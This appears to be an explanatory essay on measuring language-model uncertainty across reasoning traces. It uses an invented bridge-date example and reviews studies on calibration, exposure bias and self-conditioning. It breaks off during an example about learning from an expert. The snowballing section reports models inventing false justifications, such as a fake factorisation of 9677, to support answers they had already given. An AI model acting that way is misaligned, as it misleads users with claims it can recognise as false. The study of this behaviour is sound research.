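# Where in a Reasoning Trace a Model's Uncertainty Should Be Measured

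## What can be measured at each point of a reasoning trace

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many current models write at length before they answer. They restate the question, try an approach, check it, and sometimes abandon it. The text between the question and the final answer is the reasoning trace. Researchers who work on uncertainty quantification try to attach a number to the answer that shows how much to trust it. They have to choose where to measure, because the model's computation yields a confidence reading at every token, and the readings differ. Some researchers take the reading where a claim first appears. Others take it at the final answer, combine readings from the whole trace, train a classifier on the network's internal activity along the way, or compare several separate runs.

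### How a trace produces an answer

At each step the network processes all the text so far, question and trace alike, and at each of its layers it represents every token as a long list of numbers. These lists are its hidden states. From the top-layer hidden state at the latest token, the network computes a score z(v), the logit, for every token v in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

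p(v | text so far) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary.

At each point in a reasoning trace, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, called the next-token distribution. A sampling rule draws one token from this distribution, the token is added to the text, and the network computes a new distribution for the longer text. The final answer is generated the same way, so its probability is always conditional on the particular trace before it, including any mistakes.

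Token probability is the probability the model gave to the token it went on to write. Software usually reports its logarithm, or logprob, because the probability of an answer several tokens long is the product of its token probabilities, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. Long answers therefore tend to score lower than short ones simply because they have more tokens. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, warn that this distorts common evaluations, since length also correlates with correctness, and that averaging over the tokens reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

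Entropy describes the whole distribution instead of the one token drawn from it:

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

Entropy, measured in bits, is zero when one token has all the probability, one when two tokens share it equally, and two when four do.

### An invented trace

In an invented example, a model is asked what year the Alder Bridge, a fictional bridge, opened. The correct answer is 1894. Nothing the model learned in training is enough to determine the year, and it guesses 1889. The table shows its reasoning trace in order and marks the points where measurements can be taken.

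| Reading point | Text at that point (all invented) |
|---|---|
| Before generation | The question alone; the model has written nothing |
| First mention | "The Alder Bridge probably opened in 1889." |
| (First reuse) | "The railway station opened in 1884, so a bridge of 1889 came five years later, which is plausible." |
| Intermediate answer (second reuse) | "So the opening year seems to be 1889." |
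| Final answer | "The Alder Bridge opened in 1889." |
| After the answer | The model has stopped; a user may ask how sure it is |

Suppose each year is a single token and, just before the first mention, the model gives a probability of 0.40 to 1889, 0.30 to 1894 (the correct year), 0.20 to 1891 and 0.10 to 1887. If it guesses 1889, the token probability of the guess is 0.40. The entropy is 1.85 bits, close to the 2 bits it would be if all four years were equally likely. By the final answer, 1889 might have a probability of 0.97, now that the trace already contains it three times.

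A measurement "at the first mention" of a value may be taken just before or just after the model samples that value. The distribution that gives 1889 a probability of 0.40 is from just before the year enters the text, when the model could still produce 1894. The hidden state at the token "1889" is from one step later, after the year has been sampled, so it no longer describes an open choice.

### Five measures and the access they need

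Token probability and entropy come free with every step. The other three common measures take some extra work.

Verbal confidence is the level of confidence a model states when asked for it. The simplest prompt, as in *CaliDist* (2026), asks for a number from 0 to 100 alongside the answer. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) uses the single number and two variants. In one, the model lists two candidate answers with a probability for each. In the other, it spreads probabilities that must sum to 1 over a list of candidates, which includes "None of the above" on open-ended questions. The variants are used because a model asked for a single number can focus on the answer it already prefers. For example, it may well reply "90%" when asked about 1889 alone, but it has to leave some probability for 1894 when asked to divide the total between 1889 and its rivals. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box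 Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) also counts hedging language as verbal confidence. By that standard, the word "probably" at the first mention in the invented trace is a reading, and the hedge is gone by the final answer.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as correctness, from hidden states. Training one requires earlier runs with known outcomes, but the effort can be worthwhile because hidden states can carry information that the output distribution lacks. Lin and colleagues cite work by Ahdritz and colleagues in which small probes distinguished questions that nobody could answer from questions that a larger model could answer.

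Agreement is the share of separately sampled runs that reach the same answer. Suppose ten fresh runs on the bridge question give 1889 four times, 1894 three times, 1891 twice and 1887 once. Agreement on 1889 is 0.4. *CaliDist* uses an entropy version, which computes the entropy H over the shares of the distinct answers, divides it by the largest value H could take with that many answers, and subtracts the result from 1. On these ten runs that gives 1 − 1.85/2, or about 0.08. Because the formulas give such different results on the same runs, their numbers can't be compared across papers without checking how they were calculated. Agreement also requires deciding which answers count as the same, which is harder when the answers are paragraphs than when they are years.

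The final answer's token probability is P(answer | question, trace), while agreement approximates P(answer | question), the average of that probability over all the traces the model might have written. This is why, in the bridge example, the token probability can be 0.97 and agreement 0.4 without either being miscalculated.

| Measure | What it needs | Where one can take it |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Token probabilities | At any token the model has written |
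| Entropy | Token probabilities, for the alternatives as well | At any position, including before generation |
| Verbal confidence | Text alone | Usually with or after the answer |
| Probe | Hidden states, and labelled runs for training | At any position |
| Agreement | Several runs, text alone from each | No single position |

Researchers call a method black-box if it works through an ordinary programming interface (API) and white-box if it needs more access. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) divides white-box methods into those that need only token-level logits, those that need internal states, and those that need the weights. Even token-level logits are now hard to get from the leading closed models.

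OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove any request for logprobs unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer that setting, so they never return token probabilities, and the other GPT-6 models return none while they reason. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which covers sending requests to Claude models in OpenAI's format, lists logprobs as "Ignored". Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced logprobs for the Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI platform. J_Kvt later reported on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, and was told that this is intended for all 3.X models.

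The traces themselves are also unavailable. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. Users can get a summary written by a different model, but the newer models return an empty field by default. Google likewise offers summaries of Gemini's raw thoughts, and OpenAI describes encrypted reasoning items for GPT-5.6. A summary might leave out the sentence in which 1889 first appeared, and it includes none of the probabilities. Outside users can only ask the model to state its confidence, or ask the question many times and count the answers. Experiments that take measurements inside a trace require a model whose parameters anyone can download, or a developer's own access.

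### Calibration and discrimination

A score is calibrated if it matches how often answers with that score are right, so 80 per cent of answers scored 0.8 are right. Formally, with Y = 1 for a right answer and c for the score, Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p for every value p the score takes. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its scale. A score can have either property without the other. Lin and colleagues give the extreme case of a constant score. If a model is right half the time, a score of 0.5 on every answer is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in deciding which answers to check.

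The usual metrics are these:

- Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between score and accuracy, taken over bins of answers with similar scores and weighted by the size of each bin; zero is best.
- The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and it penalises failures of both calibration and discrimination; lower is better.
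- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly picked right answer scores higher than a randomly picked wrong one; chance is 0.5.
- PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision (the share of answers above a threshold that are right) against recall (the share of all right answers that lie above it); chance is the share of right answers in the data, so it moves from one data set to the next. Some papers take wrong answers as the target instead.
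- The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) starts from a procedure: discard answers from the lowest score upwards and track the accuracy of the rest. PRR is the gain over discarding at random, divided by the gain a perfect ranking would bring; 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Four answers are enough to show the difference between ranking and calibration. If two right answers score 0.99 and 0.97 and two wrong ones score 0.95 and 0.93, the ranking is perfect, so AUROC, PR-AUC and PRR all equal 1. The calibration is very poor, because the average score is 0.96 and half the answers are wrong. ECE is 0.46 with all four answers in one bin and 0.48 with a bin for each answer. ECE is also sensitive to binning on real data sets, and Lin and colleagues note that the choice of bins can change which method performs best. A constant score of 0.5 on the same four answers has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

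If the middle two confidences are swapped, so that a wrong answer has 0.97 and a right one has 0.95, AUROC falls to 0.75, PR-AUC to about 0.83 and PRR to about 0.57, but the one-bin ECE stays at 0.46.

Discrimination is arguably more important than calibration for choosing a reading point. Anyone with a set of labelled answers can recalibrate a well-ranked score by mapping its values onto observed accuracies, but this rescaling can't fix a score that ranks wrong answers above right ones. If confidence rises by the final answer for right and wrong claims alike, and their order stays the same, only calibration suffers, and it can be corrected. A rise that favours wrong claims is worse because it can also damage the ranking. Still, a user who wants to act only on answers with a 90 per cent chance of being right needs calibration, and models often lack it. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived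 Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) describes base models, which have had only their initial training on text, as typically well calibrated. It attributes the later deterioration to instruction tuning, in which reward models tend to favour high confidence.

When confidence is measured at several points of one run, pooling the measurements can hide miscalibration. Suppose a score of 0.8 goes with 90 per cent accuracy at the first mention of an answer and 70 per cent at the final answer. Pooling equal numbers of both gives 80 per cent accuracy, so the score looks perfectly calibrated even though it is too low at the first point and too high at the second. Lin and colleagues, who study agents (models that act over many steps with tools), therefore require calibration at each checkpoint separately. In their experiments on four models, with runs of up to 50 steps, pooling hid overconfidence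 that appeared only late in the run.

The other mistake is to multiply confidences along the run as if the steps were independent. Suppose two steps both succeed if the same fair coin lands heads. A confidence of one half is calibrated for each step, and the product is one quarter, but the run succeeds half the time. If one step needs heads and the other needs tails, the product is still one quarter, but the run never succeeds. The four mentions of 1889 in the bridge trace are like the first case because they are all true or all false, so treating them as separate pieces of evidence counts one guess four times.

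### The next word, the claim and the eventual answer

To evaluate an uncertainty reading, we have to choose which outcome to compare it with. A reading taken at "1889" could measure uncertainty about the next word, the truth of the claim, or the model's final answer.

Token probability and entropy measure uncertainty about the next word, which often has little to do with uncertainty about facts. Lin and colleagues point out that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" share one meaning, so a model that is certain of the capital can still have high entropy over how to begin the sentence. To address this, researchers compute semantic entropy over groups of sampled answers with the same meaning. The opposite failure, in which a model gives high probability to a guess, is more dangerous. Gumaan (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language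 Models*, observes that this may happen because of learned patterns, without any certainty about the fact. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, conclude that detection based on uncertainty often fails when the model has high confidence in a wrong response.

Users usually care whether the claim is true, and that does not change as the trace goes on. The claim that the Alder Bridge opened in 1889 is false throughout. A rise in confidence from 0.40 to 0.97 could be reasonable if the text in between contained a calculation or a real check, but here it contains a remark about a railway station, which fits 1891 or 1894 about as well as 1889.

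Researchers can also measure how likely the model is to give a particular final answer. Suppose a model is asked when a bridge opened, and its trace contains "probably opened in 1889", which is wrong. An observer might put the chance of 1889 as the final answer at 95 per cent and be right about the model, while learning nothing about the bridge. A probe can have the same limitation if researchers train it on labels that record whether each intermediate answer matches the final answer, because it then learns to predict the model's behaviour. Labels that record whether each intermediate answer matches the facts at least train the probe to predict correctness. The two sets of labels nearly coincide on questions the model mostly gets right, so researchers cannot tell from a good result there which one the probe has learned to predict. To find out, they need cases like the bridge, where the model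 settles on a false answer.

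## How a model's earlier output shapes what it writes next

In the invented trace about the Alder Bridge, the model could still have written the correct year, 1894, until it sampled 1889. Every later prediction was conditioned on text containing the wrong year. Researchers have studied how a model's own output affects its later output since at least 2015, under names including exposure bias, snowballing and self-conditioning. Their experiments are quite different, and only some involve anything like a false claim in a reasoning trace.

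### Exposure bias

Language models learn to predict each word of human-written text from the words before it, but when they generate text, the preceding words are their own. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) argued in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* that this difference lets errors build up. An early mistake becomes part of the input, which then no longer resembles the training data, and the model makes further mistakes because it never learned to continue from such input. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) later named this mismatch exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*.

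As a remedy, Bengio and colleagues proposed scheduled sampling, which gives the model either the true previous word or its own guess, chosen at random before each prediction. Guesses become more common as training goes on. On an image-captioning task, this raised BLEU-4, a score for overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. The result supports the theory only modestly, because using random words in place of the model's guesses also raised the score, to 29.2. Ranzato and colleagues objected that scheduled sampling keeps the original text as its target even after the input has departed from it. If the original is "I took a long walk" and the model has produced "I took a walk", training pushes it to write "walk" again. They turned to reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a whole sequence and receives a reward for the quality of the result.

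He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, doubted that exposure bias was a serious problem. They pointed out that standard training minimises the divergence between human text and the model's distribution over whole texts, the same distribution it samples from when generating. A model that learned the distribution of human text perfectly would have no mismatch between training and generation, so the damage depends on how imperfectly the model has learned, which has to be measured.

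Tianxing He and colleagues tested whether errors accumulate by having a model trained on Wikipedia articles continue either a human-written opening or one of its own. If errors accumulate, the human openings should lead to better continuations, and the advantage should grow with the length of the opening. Human openings improved automatic quality scores by about 1 per cent at most, and the advantage was no greater after 60 words than after 20. Human raters also scored the two kinds of continuation almost equally for quality, and about 3 per cent apart for consistency with the opening. Shuffling the words of the opening did much more harm, but the harm faded as the model kept writing, which the researchers called self-recovery.

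Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion with a tool from imitation learning, the study of systems that learn by copying an expert. Let ε be the model's average error per step when the preceding text is human-written, and T the number of steps. Then the total error R over a text the model generates by itself satisfies

Tε ≤ R ≤ T²ε.

The lower bound on the expected number of errors is εT, which applies when mistakes don't accumulate and each of the T steps adds ε. The upper bound is εT², which applies when a single mistake ruins every step after it, because a mistake has probability ε at each step and can lead to up to T errors. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bounds are 1 error and 100 errors.

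They then had GPT-2, a small model from 2019, continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages to up to 512 tokens, and scored each step against a version of the model fine-tuned on Wikipedia. Error grew faster than length, at a rate that looked close to quadratic. The excess over the lower bound was 61 per cent when the model always took the most probable token and 39 per cent when it sampled normally. Perplexity, the usual test of a language model, did not reflect the accumulation because it is computed on human-written text.

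The two results are closer than the papers' titles suggest. An excess of 61 per cent means 1.6 times the lower bound, while the worst case for texts of that length would be several hundred times the bound. If the excess grows in proportion to length, as Arora and colleagues report, then 39 per cent at about 500 tokens corresponds to roughly 5 per cent at 60. The study by He and colleagues used other metrics and looked at short openings, so a small effect there is compatible with a larger one later. However, their data don't show even a slow upward trend.

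The dispute is only partly relevant to reasoning traces, because both experiments measured how far the text drifts from human writing. "The Alder Bridge opened in 1889" is a normal English sentence, so the model is not in an unfamiliar context and self-recovery has nothing to repair. People who have written that a bridge opened in 1889 generally go on to treat that date as true, so a model that has learned human writing well should do the same.

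### Snowballing

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested false claims with three sets of 500 yes/no questions. The questions asked whether a number is prime, whether any US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. These problems take several steps to solve. Yet GPT-4 began its reply with "Yes" or "No" about 96 per cent of the time, and ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) about 98 per cent, so the answer came before any working. Accuracy was only 17 per cent for GPT-4 and 40 per cent for ChatGPT.

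When the models gave a wrong answer, they always went on to justify it. GPT-4 denied that 9677 is prime and falsely claimed that 13 × 745 = 9677. Zhang and colleagues asked the same model about such claims in a new session, for instance whether 13 divides 9677. ChatGPT rejected 67 per cent of its false claims, and GPT-4 rejected 87 per cent. Zhang and colleagues called the rejected claims snowballed hallucinations, because the model could identify them as false but had produced them anyway, apparently to fit the answer it had already given.

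The percentages slightly overstate the support for that interpretation. The correct verdict on every false claim was "No", so any bias towards answering "No" in the second session would raise them. Checking whether 13 divides 9677 is also easier than finding the factors of 9677 or determining that it has none. Still, the second session shows that a missing fact can't explain most of these errors.

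Asking the models to think step by step removed most of the wrong answers. They answered every senator question correctly and got at most 10 per cent of the prime questions and 30 per cent of the flight questions wrong. About 95 per cent of GPT-4's remaining failures still contained a snowballed claim, which now followed from a mistake in the working. When a model writes its reasoning first, it commits itself somewhere in the trace rather than at the opening word. These models date from 2023 and had no training in long reasoning, so the percentages are now of historical interest.

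### The argument from exponential decay

According to a well-known argument, models that write one token at a time must fail on long tasks. If each step is right with probability p, then t steps are all right with probability pᵗ. At p = 0.99, a hundred steps are all right 37 per cent of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) attributes a version of this argument to Yann LeCun, who presented a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" in 2023.

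The arithmetic is correct and also works in the other direction. The number of steps at which success falls to a rate s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p),

so a model with p = 0.99 has an even chance of finishing 69 steps, and one with p = 0.999 has an even chance of finishing 693. A gain of less than one percentage point in step accuracy makes the feasible task ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5, released in August 2025, could add up 2,176 numbers in a single answer with at least 80 per cent accuracy. On the formula that takes a step accuracy of about 99.99 per cent.

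The exponential here is compatible with the quadratic bound on exposure bias. If each step independently has a 1 per cent chance of error, the expected number of errors grows only linearly, reaching one after a hundred steps, while the chance of having made none falls exponentially. That chance matters only if a single error is fatal. The argument assumes this, and also that p stays the same throughout the task. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes violates the first assumption. On the second, *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) goes further than LeCun. It predicts in theory that a model's advantage in choosing correctly decays exponentially with the length of the reasoning, even on tasks with a single path and nothing to search. Experiments are needed to establish whether p really falls, and why.

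### Self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues built a simple task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of a hundred common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the user supplies a word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to the running sum and report the new total. The main experiment used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without intermediate reasoning.

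All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without an error. The models made almost no errors when tested only on looking up a number or only on adding two numbers. The errors arose when they also had to keep track of a total.

The formula pᵗ predicts that the chance of a flawless record falls with each turn, even if p stays constant. To find out whether p itself changes, Sinha and colleagues computed turn accuracy, which checks each update against the model's own previous total. If the true sum is 40, the model has written 41 and the next number is 5, then 46 counts as correct. An earlier mistake therefore doesn't by itself lower turn accuracy, but turn accuracy still fell as the conversation went on.

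A model's accuracy may decline over many turns because the text gets longer, or because the errors in the text cause more errors. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, wrong at a chosen rate, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If the history contains no errors, any decline since turn 1 must come from length. Any further decline when errors are added to a history of the same length must come from the errors.

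Even after an entirely correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value. It fell further as the share of injected errors rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Larger models coped better with length. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a clean history, but they still got worse as errors accumulated. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is the downside of a useful skill. A model that picks up a task from a few correct examples is continuing the pattern in its context, and it can continue a pattern of wrong sums in the same way.

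When Sinha and colleagues let Qwen3 models reason before each answer, accuracy at turn 100 was stable regardless of the error rate in earlier answers, even when all of them were wrong. They offer two explanations for this encouraging result. Reinforcement learning may have made these models less inclined to continue a pattern and more inclined to get the answer right, much as Ranzato and colleagues had hoped a decade earlier. Or the cause may be the format, because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns and the model starts each turn afresh. The traces they inspected did not refer back to earlier answers.

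If the format is the cause, the result provides little evidence about mistakes inside a trace, which remain in the context until the model has answered. Some of the other experiments support this explanation. Gemma3 models prompted to reason step by step, with their earlier reasoning left in the context, still conditioned on errors. However, these models also lacked the reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate either cause. Models without thinking improved when a sliding window removed all but the most recent turns. Prompts to check the previous total worked less well. They helped Gemma3 until the extra text filled its context, and they barely helped Qwen3. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long puzzles and algorithmic tasks, likewise found that isolating each step from the others made execution reliable, and that shortening the context was not the main reason.

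The evidence from outside controlled experiments is weaker. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures of AI agents on three benchmarks and judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20 per cent of them on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33 per cent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 per cent on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world). They looked for agents that repeated their earlier mistakes, but an agent might also do that because it is bad at the task, so these figures are rough.

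### A direction for commitment

The running sum shows that errors in the context lead to more errors, but it doesn't show what changes inside the network. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) looked for the mechanism in an even smaller setting, a conversation with two questions.

Armstrong took 120 subjects (activities, foods, animals and social groups) and wrote six yes/no questions for each kind, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?". This gives 30 ordered pairs of different questions per subject, or 3,600 in total. For each pair, Armstrong asks the model the first question, inserts "Yes" as the model's answer in one version of the conversation and "No" in the other, and then asks the second question. The two versions differ by only one token, so any difference in the second answer must come from that token.

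The measure is the coupling,

κ = ℓ(second answer | first answer Yes) − ℓ(second answer | first answer No),

where ℓ is the log-odds of "Yes", the logarithm of its probability divided by that of "No". If the probability of a second "Yes" is 0.6 after "Yes" and 0.5 after "No", then κ = ln(0.6/0.4) − ln(0.5/0.5) ≈ 0.41. A positive coupling means that the first answer pulls the second the same way.

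The inserted word had an effect in all 22 open-weight models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In 21 of them, it changed the probability of a second "Yes" by between 6 and 22 percentage points on average. In Qwen3-0.6B the change was 71 points, and the model apparently did little more than repeat the first answer. The coupling was often negative, meaning that a first "Yes" made a second one less likely. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 19 per cent of pairs had a positive coupling. A negative coupling isn't necessarily inconsistent, because someone who has said that chess is a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby.

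To locate the influence within the model, Armstrong compared the hidden states at the inserted token. For each question, subtracting the state after "No" from the state after "Yes" gives a vector called the commitment direction. Pairs of questions with similar directions tended to have a positive coupling, and the rank correlation between similarity and coupling ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across the models. Averaging the directions over many questions gave one shared direction for each model.

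Armstrong then removed that direction. Write h for a hidden state, g for the shared direction (scaled to length one) and m for the average component along g in ordinary text. The edit

h ← h − ((h · g) − m) g

sets the component along g to its ordinary value and leaves the rest of the state alone. Applied across a band of layers, it left at most 17 per cent of the coupling in any model, whereas removing a random direction left between 75 per cent and all of it. The result held for second questions on which the model was nearly certain as well as for those on which it wavered.

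The way later layers use the direction varied much more. In the smallest models, ten attention heads (components that carry information from one token to another) accounted for the whole coupling, but at 70 billion parameters and above they accounted for 28 to 40 per cent. Instruction tuning increased the number of questions on which the direction pushed the answer the opposite way. In one version of Qwen3-4B, replacing a system prompt about an opinion survey with one about a helpful assistant raised the share of positive couplings from 12 to 81 per cent. An earlier answer is therefore unlikely to bias later ones by a fixed amount that could be subtracted.

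It is less clear that the direction represents commitment. Armstrong computed it as the difference between "Yes" and "No", so it must carry information about yes and no in general. Removing it also changed answers to standalone questions, where the model had no earlier answer to commit to. In the gentler version of the edit, which leaves the first token of the text unchanged, Qwen3-1.7B kept only 60 per cent of its standalone answers and Qwen3-4B kept 66 per cent, though 16 of the 19 instruction-tuned models kept at least 90 per cent.

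The setting also differs from a reasoning trace. Armstrong inserted the first answers, every question was binary, and the Qwen3 models, which can reason before answering, had thinking disabled. Many of the questions ask for opinions, so the experiment measures influence but not errors. A year such as 1889, written in the middle of a long argument, may change the hidden states in a different way, or in several ways.

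### Staying with an answer already given

The influence of an earlier answer is easier to interpret when the second question is the same as the first. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked again. The first answer was visible in the second round of some conversations and replaced with "xx" in others. The second prompt also included advice from another (fictitious) model, which agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank.

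Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1 per cent of the time when that answer was visible. It never changed its answer when the first one was visible and the advice was blank. GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also favoured visible answers.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the models were only copying. They asked which of two numbers is even, a question no model gets wrong, and presented the wrong answer as the model's own. The model abandoned that answer 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent for its own correct answers, which rules out blind copying and shows that it was still processing the question. The result is less reassuring about the Alder Bridge, because a model can reject a false answer about even numbers by checking the numbers, but nothing in its knowledge contradicts 1889.

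The models did not always keep their first answers. When given contrary advice, Gemma switched in 85 per cent of cases if its first answer was hidden and 39 per cent if it was visible. Its confidence moved about two and a half times as far as the stated reliability of the advice justified. However, a model in the middle of a trace normally receives no outside advice, so unless it writes an objection itself, the only opinion in the context is the one it already gave.

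### Wrong turns in long reasoning

Reasoning models write objections, check their work and try other approaches, and the hope is that this frees them from early mistakes. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines how often it does, using 6,000 traces from four reasoning models on 1,500 hard mathematics problems. Another language model, GLM-4.7, labeled the earliest wrong commitment in each trace, meaning an error that substantially restricts the reasoning after it. The paper calls this error a trap if later checks and fresh attempts fail to undo it.

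In a sample of 484 failed traces, 89 per cent contained a trap, ranging from 93 per cent for the smallest model to 80 per cent for the largest. The labels deserve some caution because the labelling model had the correct answers, and with hindsight an early error is easy to find in almost any failed solution. Two human annotators agreed with 93 per cent of a sample of 100 labels, which shows that the labels describe the traces reasonably well, but not that the early errors caused the failures.

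Chen and colleagues' restart experiment tests the cause. They cut failed traces at different points, let the model continue from there with the same budget, and counted how often it reached the correct answer:

| Model | Cut before the wrong commitment | Cut at a later attempt to repair it | Cut at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.9% | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-8B | 16.5% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
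| GPT-OSS-20B | 17.5% | 6.7% | 4.3% |

Removing the wrong commitment worked better than leaving it in and resuming where the model had begun to question it, and more than twice as well for the 20-billion-parameter model. So the text of the error does make these models less likely to succeed, even when they are checking their work. But over 80 per cent of restarts still failed after the error was removed. Most failures on problems this hard would probably have happened anyway, and the early commitment is often a symptom of not knowing how to solve the problem.

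*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that act in fully predictable environments. Agents that chose one step at a time seldom succeeded after an early mistake, while those that simulated the consequences of a choice before making it recovered consistently.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that thinking eliminates self-conditioning, probably because the errors were in different places. In the running-sum task, the wrong totals were in earlier turns, and the model could recompute the sum in each new trace from the words and the dictionary. In the mathematics problems, the error was in the trace the model was still writing, and later steps depended on it. The Alder Bridge example is like the mathematics problems, except that the model also has no information from which to work out the year.

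### More errors and more confidence in an error

Two different effects have come up under the heading of commitment. One is that a text with errors in it makes further errors more likely:

Pr(next step wrong | earlier errors) > Pr(next step wrong | no earlier errors).

The other is that a false claim becomes more probable to the model once the model has made it:

P(claim | text containing the claim) > P(claim | text before the claim).

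The first concerns whether new steps are right, while the second concerns one claim already in the text. People tend to confuse them because both begin with a mistake and end badly, but either can occur alone.

Sinha and colleagues measured only turn accuracy. Their models got more sums wrong, but turn accuracy doesn't show how much probability the models gave those wrong sums. A model could make more errors while its distribution over totals became flatter, in which case its rising entropy would indicate that errors were more likely. The results on the snowballed factors of 9677 and the mathematical traps are also counts of errors.

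Kumaran and colleagues report the clearest case of a model becoming more overconfident without making new errors. When the first answer was visible and the advice was blank, Gemma never changed its answer, so it could not have made new errors. Its overconfidence was still 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.001 when the answer was hidden.

Fixing one effect may therefore not fix the other. In the bridge trace, the subtraction of 1884 from 1889 is correct, and the conclusion repeats the first guess without adding a new false claim. A model with no self-conditioning could write that trace and still give 1889 a probability of 0.97 at the end.

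## Why a repeated claim looks more certain than it is

By the end of the trace about the Alder Bridge, the probability the model assigns to "1889" has risen from 0.40 to 0.97. The model computes the later number from a text that already contains the year, which makes "1889" very likely to come next. It is a mistake to read 0.97 as the chance that the bridge opened in 1889.

### Conditional and unconditional confidence

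In *Unconditional Truthfulness*, Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) distinguish conditional from unconditional confidence. Conditional confidence is ordinary token probability, which takes the earlier text as given. Unconditional confidence is the probability that a statement is correct, regardless of what the model wrote earlier. They relate the two in a simplified setting where every step is either right or wrong.

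Let A mean that the first step of a trace is right, and B that the second step is right. The second step can be right after a right first step or after a wrong one, so

P(B) = P(B and A) + P(B and not A).

By the definition of conditional probability, P(B and A) = P(B | A) P(A), and the other term expands in the same way. This gives the law of total probability:

P(B) = P(B | A) P(A) + P(B | not A) (1 − P(A)).

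Suppose the first step is right with probability 0.4, and the second is right with probability 0.95 if the first is and 0.05 if it isn't. Then

P(B) = 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.38 + 0.03 = 0.41.

The model displays 0.95 because it continues as though the first step were right. Later steps of the same kind are only slightly more likely to be right, with probability 0.419 for the third and 0.427 for the fourth, but the model still displays 0.95. If the second step merely repeats the first, as in the bridge trace, P(B | A) is 1 and P(B | not A) is 0, so P(B) stays at 0.40 however often the model writes the year.

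Vazhentsev and colleagues asked Gemma 7b which language has the most speakers worldwide without being an official language of the United States, and its wrong answer began with "Spanish". The model gave that first token a low probability and all the others high probabilities, so the average confidence score for the whole answer was high. They then trained a small regression model, TAD, to make the scores of later tokens reflect the uncertainty in earlier ones.

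The derivation assumes that each token depends only on the one before. Vazhentsev and colleagues defend this by noting that Gemma 7b's attention was highest on the immediately preceding token in 76 per cent of cases. That is weak support, because the year that matters in a reasoning trace may be hundreds of tokens back. The formula also needs P(B | not A), which the model never outputs. If the second step were a good independent check, that number could be high, and with 0.80 in place of 0.05 the result would be 0.86. The starting value of 0.4 is useful only if token probabilities at the first step roughly match the chance of being right.

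A subtler problem with the displayed 0.95 is that the model conditions on text containing "1889", not on 1889 being true. Models can sometimes distinguish the two, as the experiment with even numbers showed. The formula therefore describes a bad case, which a model approaches when it has no information that contradicts the claim.

### Why a guess is not evidence

If someone else writes that a bridge opened in 1889, that is a reason to believe it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains why the same sentence gives a model no reason to believe it when the model sampled the sentence itself.

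Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize in it and the other with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records of the expert's choices. When the model watches the expert open box 1, it can infer by Bayes' rule that the prize is there:

P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

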